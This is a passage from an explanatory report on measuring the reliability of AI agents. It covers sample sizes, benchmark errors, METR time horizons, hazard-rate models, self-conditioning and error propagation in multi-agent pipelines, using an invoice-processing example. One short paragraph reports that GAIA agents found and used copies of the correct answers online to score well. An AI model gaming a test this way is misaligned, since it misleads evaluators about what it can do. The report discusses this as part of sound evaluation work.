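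All these figures assume the trials are independent, and repeating a task doesn't produce a new independent task. The τ-bench tests used 26 tasks, each run five times. If an agent passed all 130 runs and the runs were independent, its failure rate would probably be below 2.3%. If the agent behaves the same way each time a task is repeated, the test amounts to 26 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%. A company that tests its reader on 3,000 invoices from ten suppliers has a similar problem if each supplier always uses the same layout.

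Pan and colleagues show how dependence between events can change a conclusion. They analysed disengagements of self-driving cars in California, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall slightly between December 2017 and November 2019. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from zero.

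The answers used for grading must also have a lower error rate than the one claimed for the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists wrong passenger details, answers that broke the airline's policy, and requests for dates already past. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy is 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones. If one answer in 200 is wrong, grading against those answers can't establish that a model errs less than once in 1,000, unless somebody investigates each disagreement.

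An agent can also score well on a test by looking up the answers, in which case even a flawless run of 3,000 questions would not show that it is reliable. The Princeton group found that its GAIA agents had access to a file containing the correct answers, and that in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosts a copy of them. Princeton has since blocked these routes.

### What the evidence is conditional on

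Even 2,995 flawless trials establish a failure rate only for the mix of inputs the company sampled, with its particular shares of credit notes, scanned pages and foreign currencies.

The company can prepare for a change in that mix by measuring each kind of document separately and then weighting the results by the shares it expects. To show that the reader fails on fewer than 1 credit note in 100, the company needs it to process 299 credit notes without an error. If only 2 in every 100 documents are credit notes, it would take about 15,000 incoming documents to get that many, so the company should select credit notes deliberately. Reliability engineers also test under the most difficult conditions. Pan and colleagues recommend such accelerated testing for AI, for example with corrupted inputs and broken tools. It finds failures faster, but it doesn't give a failure rate for normal use unless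 the company also knows how often those conditions occur.

Weighting works only for categories that somebody has thought of. If a supplier starts sending photographs of handwritten invoices, the old results don't apply to them, and the company may not notice that the mix has changed until payments go wrong. So Pan and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring a system after release and to treat the original tests as valid only while conditions stay materially the same.

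Reliability also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy on τ-bench fell by about 13% when users reworded their requests, while GPT-5.5's didn't fall at all. On GAIA, however, even GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by about 9%. A developer who edits an instruction to fix one mistake may therefore cause others. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and they warn that another scaffold could produce a quite different reliability profile.

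A new version of a model is usually better on average, but it can still make errors on documents that the old version read correctly. Pan and colleagues say that any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow calls for a record of the change and fresh tests of whatever it affects. How much to retest is a matter of judgement. Having to test 2,995 new invoices after every prompt edit would discourage a company from making edits, but if it never retested, it would be relying on evidence about a system it no longer uses. Rerunning the old cases is a sensible first check, especially if the company has kept the ones that caused trouble. However, it can't restore the original statistical claim if the developer has since adjusted the prompt until the system got those cases right.

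### Whether the demand is well defined

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer directly to language-model agents. That definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions. These requirements are hard to meet for an agent, because it can reach a correct result in an unsafe way, it may encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing.

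A general-purpose model considered by itself has no single failure rate to establish, because there is no single mix of tasks for a model that writes poems, reads invoices and books flights. Scores from one kind of task are a poor guide to another. For example, Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. No amount of testing could therefore establish that the model is reliable in general before a developer builds with it.

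The objection is much weaker against a component with a fixed job. The company can define a wrong record, collect last year's invoices, and freeze the prompt and the model version. Reliability First is then a clear demand that the company can often meet. An agent told to "settle this month's invoices" falls in between, because it chooses its own actions. The company can narrow the conditions by letting the agent use only three tools and write only to known suppliers, but each restriction removes some of the reason for using an agent.

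A supporter of Reliability First might make the more modest demand that every model meet a minimum standard. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, along these lines, that an organisation could require certain levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to real work, with stricter levels where no human reviews the output. Such a standard is practical because bad components can be detected in few trials. A model that misreads 5% of invoices has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in the first 59. A short test can therefore rule out a poor model, although it takes thousands of trials to show that a very good one is reliable.

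Even after a component passes that standard, the company still has to test it in its actual job, which for most components depends on the rest of the system. Nobody knows what mix of records the checker has to be reliable on until the company has chosen a reader and run it on real invoices.

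## How success falls with task length in practice

The product formula assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same simple step repeatedly and by giving agents tasks of different lengths. The results seem to conflict, because models tend to become less accurate during a long run, but agents fail less often on very long tasks than they would if every hour were as risky as the first.

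### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a plan they are given, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct totals are 40 and 25.

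The researchers gave the task to seven models of different sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Its accuracy over the 15 turns must therefore have averaged less than about 95.5% per step.

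A single-step test would have shown almost no difference between the larger models and most of the smaller ones, although the larger models kept going for many more turns. Sinha and colleagues also tested the two halves of the step separately, and the models did much better at just looking up numbers or just adding them than at doing both. High scores on the separate operations would therefore have overstated how well the models could do both together, even in this simple task.

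### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last reported total, even if that total was wrong, so that one early error would not make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation was long, or because the model's own earlier mistakes in it made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If only length mattered, changing the share of wrong answers would not affect accuracy.

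Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless history, so length alone did some harm. It was lower still when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a flawless history, but they too got worse as the researchers inserted more errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

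However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so soon. That figure counts only runs without a single mistake, and in such a run the model has no mistakes of its own to imitate. The early failures must come from ordinary slips and the growing length of the conversation. Self-conditioning lowers accuracy after the first mistake, when a chain that needs every step to be right has already failed. It is a bigger problem for a system that relies on recovery, because the model becomes less accurate when it needs to correct a mistake.

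### Reasoning models and other remedies

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are largely unaffected by self-conditioning. When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest this is because training that rewards correct results may weaken the habit of simply continuing the text, and because the software removes the working from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. Since developers now commonly build agents on reasoning models, self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was in early 2025.

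Written reasoning also lets a model do far more in one go. In 2025 the researchers measured the largest number of words that each model could total in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not exceed six. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Developers have since replaced these models, so the counts are now useful mainly for showing how much the reasoning helped.

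Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models that answered without reasoning. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total. The invoice company could similarly start a new conversation for each invoice, but the agent would then forget that a supplier had written yesterday about a new bank account. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checking used up the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

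It is less clear how often self-conditioning spoils real work. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They estimate that these made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. This is fairly weak evidence of self-conditioning, since an agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't find a better approach.

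### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of whole agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

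A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A short task repeated many times still counts as a short task, so METR regards 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, if a clerk needs five minutes for an invoice, the company's 500 invoices a week are 500 short tasks, rather than one task of about 42 hours.

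The table shows METR's estimates for three models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from METR's original study, as cited in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). The figures for GPT-5 come from METR's report on that model, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
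|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 7% |

From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. These three models don't fit that pattern well, though it may hold over the whole period since 2019. Some of the difference may be because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the second and third estimates.

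The third row is also very uncertain. After METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would need for them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

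*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newer evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks than its earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

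### An agent with a half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. In his 2025 paper, Ord suggests that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. Here a minute is a minute of human working time. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon. If T₅₀ is that horizon and t is the length of the task, then

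probability of success = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The product formula applies here too, with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a sixteen-hour one.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 25% of the 50% horizon, which Ord judged close enough given how noisy the data were. He took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

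Human performance didn't fit the constant-hazard model. The people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded at only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord also points out that the result may come from combining people of different abilities, with the more able ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

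### A falling hazard rate

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients last. It has one more parameter than the constant-hazard model, the shape k:

probability of success = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

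Ord changed his mind in February 2026, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded by Hamilton's finding that the shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, because a formula with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well. The AI models' values of k cluster around 0.6 and have changed little as models improved, whereas the value for human beings is about 0.37.

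The choice of formula matters most for task lengths far from the 50% horizon. The table compares the two formulas for an agent whose 50% horizon is ten hours.

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | about 9 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| 90% horizon | about 1.5 hours | about 26 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 3.2 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| Success on a one-hour task | 93% | 84% |
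| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard rate therefore helps somebody who wants an occasional success on a very long task, but hurts somebody who wants short tasks done without mistakes. In 2025 Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With k at 0.6, the delay would be nearly six years. Horizons have doubled faster since then. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, the delay would be about two years, or about three and a half with k at 0.6.

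These calculations depend on the Weibull formula, which the data don't favour over METR's own. METR uses a log-logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. Hamilton found that each formula was the better fit for seven models, and Ord describes the log-logistic fit as slightly better overall. Ord also notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull, so an agent with a Weibull horizon of 30 seconds would have a log-logistic horizon of about ten minutes. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

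METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A company with a short task of its own can avoid the problem by measuring that task directly. If the ten-hour agent pays the invoices, and five-minute invoices are like METR's five-minute tasks, it would get about 3 of the week's 500 invoices wrong with a constant hazard rate and about 19 under the Weibull formula. Carefully checking one week's invoices would probably show which figure is closer, and the evidence would come from invoices rather than software.

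### Why the hazard rate falls

In the running-sum experiment, models got worse as they went on. But a falling hazard rate can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had already noted in 2025, so it doesn't require agents to become safer during a task.

The same thing happened in the earlier example, where one task in ten was hard. The agent failed most of the hard tasks early, so the remaining tasks were mostly easy, but it had not improved at either kind.

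The agent's overall hourly failure rate could fall even if it got worse at both easy and hard tasks. Suppose it attempts 100 of each, and its chance of failing in any one hour rises steadily over five hours, from 1% to 2% on the easy tasks and from 50% to 60% on the hard ones. In the first hour it fails at 51 of the 200 tasks, or about 26%. By the start of the fifth hour, about 95 easy tasks and 5 hard ones are still going well, and it fails at only about 5% of them during that hour.

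METR's data can't show what happens within a run, because METR scores a task after the agent has finished it and compares short tasks with different, longer ones. The survival formulas treat a two-hour task as if it were the first half of a four-hour task. Sinha and colleagues tracked accuracy from turn to turn within the same run. Their finding that accuracy falls within runs is therefore consistent with a fitted hazard rate that falls across tasks.

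There is also direct evidence of a mixture in METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 passed all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run of every task, it would have passed all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Its 50% success rate is therefore better understood as an average across tasks than as its chance of success on each one.

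A mixture of easy and hard tasks also affects what happens when a developer links short tasks together. With a constant hazard rate, ten one-hour tasks in a row are exactly as risky as one ten-hour task. Under the Weibull formula with k at 0.6, an agent that completes a ten-hour task half the time completes a one-hour task 84% of the time. If the tasks are unrelated, it completes ten one-hour tasks in a row only about 18% of the time, because each new task is another chance to meet a hard one. A good score on long tasks therefore does not guarantee success on a long series of short ones.

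### What a longer task measures

Longer tasks also tend to be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He estimated the relationship between difficulty and human completion time from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty was almost flat for tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

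This fits poorly with both survival formulas, which assume that every extra minute adds some risk. A task that takes a person 30 minutes doesn't seem much harder for an AI system than one that takes 2, perhaps because people spend the extra time on reading and typing that a model does almost instantly. Extrapolating from a ten-hour horizon to a five-minute task crosses this flat region, which is another reason to measure the five-minute task directly.

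The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the successful attempts and treats the average as exact. Also counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's people were all faster or slower than typical experts by the usual difference between individuals, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about 4 hours or 23. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

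Some of the measurements also rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which contains the time horizons of the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5's at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

All this makes the trend more trustworthy than the figure for any one model. Forecasters can use METR's results with some confidence to estimate how fast agents are improving, but the results are less reliable for predicting whether a particular agent can do a two-hour job, especially if the job isn't software. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic marking.

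### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish real tasks delegated by its researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

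Success falls more slowly with task length here than it would under a constant hazard rate. With a constant rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would mean about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual figure was 35%. In March, the longer tasks had a 13% success rate, compared with a predicted 5%. Both months fit a Weibull shape parameter of roughly 0.45, lower than the 0.6 that Hamilton found in METR's data.

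But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they give an agent an eight-hour task only when it looks unusually suitable, the longer tasks will be easier than a random selection of tasks that long, and success will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it does. Their choices may also have changed between March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better delegation could both have contributed to the improvement.

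The kind of task made a larger difference than its length. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This 54-percentage-point gap is about five times the gap between the two length bands in October. One possible reason is that an agent monitoring a training run can check again later, whereas a single bug can make a whole program useless. Another is that the coding may be harder. Success rates alone can't show which explanation is right, but developers need to know, because a second check helps only with mistakes that can still be caught.

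## How errors and omissions pass from stage to stage

Whether a later stage can catch a mistake depends largely on what information it receives. Suppose the invoice reader records €6,310 as €7,120. The checker receives only this record, not the invoice. It calculates that the order cost 8% more than last year's, which the contract allows, and outputs "pay". At the end of the month, the accountant sees that spending on this supplier has risen a little. All the arithmetic after the reader's error was correct, but the error became harder to recognise at every step.

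### How a wrong number becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this process in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent copies figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings. In the paper's example, the analyst uses a false figure for Boeing's costs to calculate an 8.3% increase. The writer then attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

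Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on 140 questions and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing most amounts by 15% to 40%. They then asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings, to look for suspicious claims after each stage. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

Part of this decline may be harmless, because a judge can't flag a false figure that has already been dropped from the text. In a separate run without any checks, 92.2% of the false figures were still present after the analyst, but only 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. The writer presumably dropped some of them, along with many true ones, because a short report has no room for every number.

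The paper's model has four states, named after the form an error takes: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. It is a first-order Markov process, so the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the present state. To estimate these chances, Singh and Pawar used ordinary code at each of the three handoffs to compare the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Handoff | Form of the error | Errors caught | Errors missed |
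|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived figure | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 10.7% | 89.3% |

An error reaches the final report if all three checks miss it, so the model multiplies the figures in the last column:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

In fact, 16.2% of the errors survived. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the checks failed to match, but their results suggest a larger problem with the model. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. They would have caught 89.4% if they had missed errors independently. The second and third checks caught only about 6% of the errors that got past the first, so the first must already have caught nearly everything the second did.

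So an error's history affects its chance of being caught later. If the code can't match a number at the first handoff because of its form, the same code will probably fail to match it at the second. The measured rates usefully describe where errors went undetected in this pipeline, but multiplying them gives too optimistic a forecast. That also casts doubt on the paper's prediction that only 8% to 12% of errors would survive in a pipeline of six agents with checks.

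### The limits of suspicion

Without reference values, even more capable models miss some false figures. Singh and Pawar compared five models on the researcher's raw output, where the errors are easiest to see. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% of them, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five, detected 87.0%. All five did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be 13% too high and still look normal.

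Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling and estimate that even Qwen3.5-397B would detect only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report. Their estimate is a projection that scales the model's score by the decline they had measured for GPT-4o. Newer models may well do better, especially if they remember the filings or can look them up. But if €6,310 and €7,120 are both ordinary prices for an order, no model, however intelligent, can tell from the record alone which one was on the invoice.

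This is why the paper recommends putting the first check at the first handoff, while each number still has the form it has in the source. With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. This comparison does not isolate timing as fully as Singh and Pawar say, because the early checks passed corrections on to the next agent, while the final check had no agent after it and could not correct anything. An invoice company could hold a payment that failed its last check. Since a payment is still a number, comparing it with the original invoice would work nearly as well at the end as at the beginning. The case for checking early is strongest when later stages change the form of the facts, as they do in a report.

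### When a later stage can recover

Agents that work alone correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors in computer desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. These agents could look at the screen again, while the analyst in the financial pipeline had only the researcher's text to look at.

Chains of agents can also improve on a poor start if each agent sees the original request. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models answer a factual question in turn, with each model reading the question and all the earlier answers. Between the first and third answers, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

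These results suggest that a stage's access to the original problem matters, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied only that access in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. Re-derivability here means the share of the information a stage needs that it can rebuild from the original problem.

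Their pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. The researchers gave the original problem to the first stage and to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. In each arrangement, they inserted a bogus step and a line stating a wrong answer into the first stage's output, and compared this with a run without the insertion. They used 120 problems from GSM-Hard, a benchmark of school-level word problems with awkward numbers, and four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

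| Model | Problem hidden, no fault | Problem hidden, fault | Problem shown to all, no fault | Problem shown to all, fault | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 51.7% |

When the fault was present, Qwen3-14B kept only 37% of its fault-free accuracy with the problem hidden and 69% with the problem shown to every stage. Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the first stage after the fault, which took only about 60 extra tokens per problem. Llama did so badly with the problem hidden that the fault made no detectable difference.

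To test whether the extra text helped because of its content, the researchers replaced words of the problem with blanks, which left the prompt about the same length. Qwen3-14B kept 22% of its fault-free accuracy when every word was blank, 43% when half were visible and 69% when all were visible. The other three models followed the same pattern.

Letting each stage read everything that earlier stages had written was no substitute for showing it the original problem. That history included the fault, and adding the problem to it raised accuracy on all four models. An inspector, an extra agent that reviews the work, also did better when it could see the problem, beating one that couldn't by 36 to 61 percentage points. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers on the two Qwen models, and on pipelines without a fault it lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama.

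Some faults did lasting damage even when the later stages had everything they needed. On a task that involved tracking a position on a grid, Qwen3-14B with the problem restored kept only 22.5% of its accuracy and Phi-4 only 5.8%. The inserted fault did little damage on true-or-false questions, but it was also weaker there. A stage that can rebuild the right answer may still follow the wrong message it receives. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they still described the original problem as unavailable even when the stage had it. Either way, "decides" in the paper's title is too strong. Access to the source makes recovery possible, but how often a model recovers has to be measured.

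The score also depends on which stage contains the fault. Qwen3-14B scored between 20% and 33% when the fault was in any of the first three stages, and 1.7% when it was in the last, where no later stage remained to repair it.

### True messages that leave something out

The table also shows that giving Qwen3-14B's later stages the problem raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 86.7% even when nobody had inserted an error. Ordinary handoffs were evidently losing information that the later stages needed.

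The first stage might receive the problem "Anna has 13 apples, which is 3 more than twice as many as Ben has. How many does Ben have?" and pass on only the quantities 13, 3 and 2 and the question. Everything it passes on is correct, but the next stage can't work out that the answer is 5 because the message leaves out how the numbers are related.

In another paper, *The Decomposition Tax*, the same researchers (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss. They ran 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from GSM-Hard and 200 from MATH-500, a set of harder competition-style problems. Their main pipeline has four stages, the first of which lists the quantities and the question. In one version, each later stage sees only the previous stage's output, while in the other it also sees the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stages, instructions and limit on output length.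 The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy between them.

The largest difference was for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500. It solved 15.0% of the problems when later stages did not receive them and 55.5% when they did. In a single call, it solved 79.5%. The table compares gemma-3-12B with the three newest models in the study.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Pipeline, problem hidden | Pipeline, problem shown | Single call |
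|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline under the same output limit, 17 had a clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. A good single-call score did little to prevent a loss, since gemma-4-12B had the best such score of these four and still lost 37 points.

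Where a single call clearly beat the pipeline, showing the problem again typically recovered about 63% of the gap. Even with the problem restored, the main pipeline's accuracy averaged 12 points below a single call's. A pipeline was therefore the wrong choice for these problems. Companies have other reasons to split work up, such as keeping the component that reads outside documents away from the one that can move money, but they should weigh the lost accuracy against those reasons.

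As in the study of faults, the researchers tested whether the extra text helped merely by being there. Their placebo kept the problem's layout but blanked out all but at most one word. It recovered none of the lost accuracy on GSM-Hard, where it changed three models' scores by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. The researchers did not run a placebo on MATH-500. They had predicted that the benefit would grow in proportion to the amount of text restored, but it did not. Restoring half of the problem recovered almost nothing, and restoring three-quarters recovered 15% to 40% of the loss. This is plausible for mathematics, where one missing condition can make a problem unsolvable.

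### The effect of one instruction

In a shorter pipeline of three stages, Bu and colleagues varied only the instruction to the stage that passes the problem on. One version asked for the numerical quantities and the question, and the other also asked for "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether the instruction asked for a list or prose. The table shows how many points of accuracy gemma-3-12B lost on MATH-500 under each instruction.

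| What the message should contain | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With a list, five extra words reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The loss fell for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose probably helps because it is hard to write a sentence about two quantities without saying how they are related.

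An invoice reader could easily have the same fault. Suppose an invoice lists goods for €5,000 and notes that the customer has already paid a deposit of €500. A reader told to list all amounts returns €5,000 and €500. Both are correct, and a clerk who checks the record amount by amount will give it full marks. But the payer can't tell from these two figures whether to send €4,500, €5,000 or €5,500.

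The remedy does not always work. When the researchers removed the mathematical vocabulary from every stage's instructions, the three-stage pipeline lost much less accuracy, but the four-stage one lost about as much as before. The size of the loss depends on details of wording whose effects are hard to predict.

### Why the repair belongs after the loss

If a developer can show the original problem to only one later stage, it may work best to choose a stage after the point where information is lost, even though showing it earlier could benefit more stages. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which the second stage receives a full restatement of the problem but passes on only a condensed list. Showing the original problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second on all seven models and both benchmarks. On gemma-3-12B, showing it to the third stage recovered 23.5 of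 the 25 points recovered by showing it to every stage.

Showing it to the second stage lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.5 to 7 points for all seven models. The second stage had little to gain, because it already had a good restatement and anything else it learned still had to fit into the condensed list, but it is less clear why accuracy fell.

This advice is compatible with checking facts early. A check before the first handoff stops a false number from spreading, but it can't restore a relationship that a later stage leaves out. The stage after the omission needs access to the source to restore it.

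The researchers tested whether a developer could identify a harmful handoff by reading the instructions. Their proposed rule was that a condensed message would hurt a stage that must output only an expression, but not a stage that may reason step by step, because the second could work out what was missing. They wrote down seven predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of these could distinguish their rule from a simpler one based only on the type of message. Three of those four failed and the other turned out to be untestable, so the researchers rejected the rule.

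In one of the new pipelines, the result was the opposite of what was expected. On gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the stage that reasoned step by step gained 46 points, while showing it to the stage that output only an expression gained 9. One possible reason is that the reasoning stage did most of the problem-solving, so it had the most use for the missing information. The paper concludes that developers should measure the loss one stage at a time.

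### Larger models and other kinds of work

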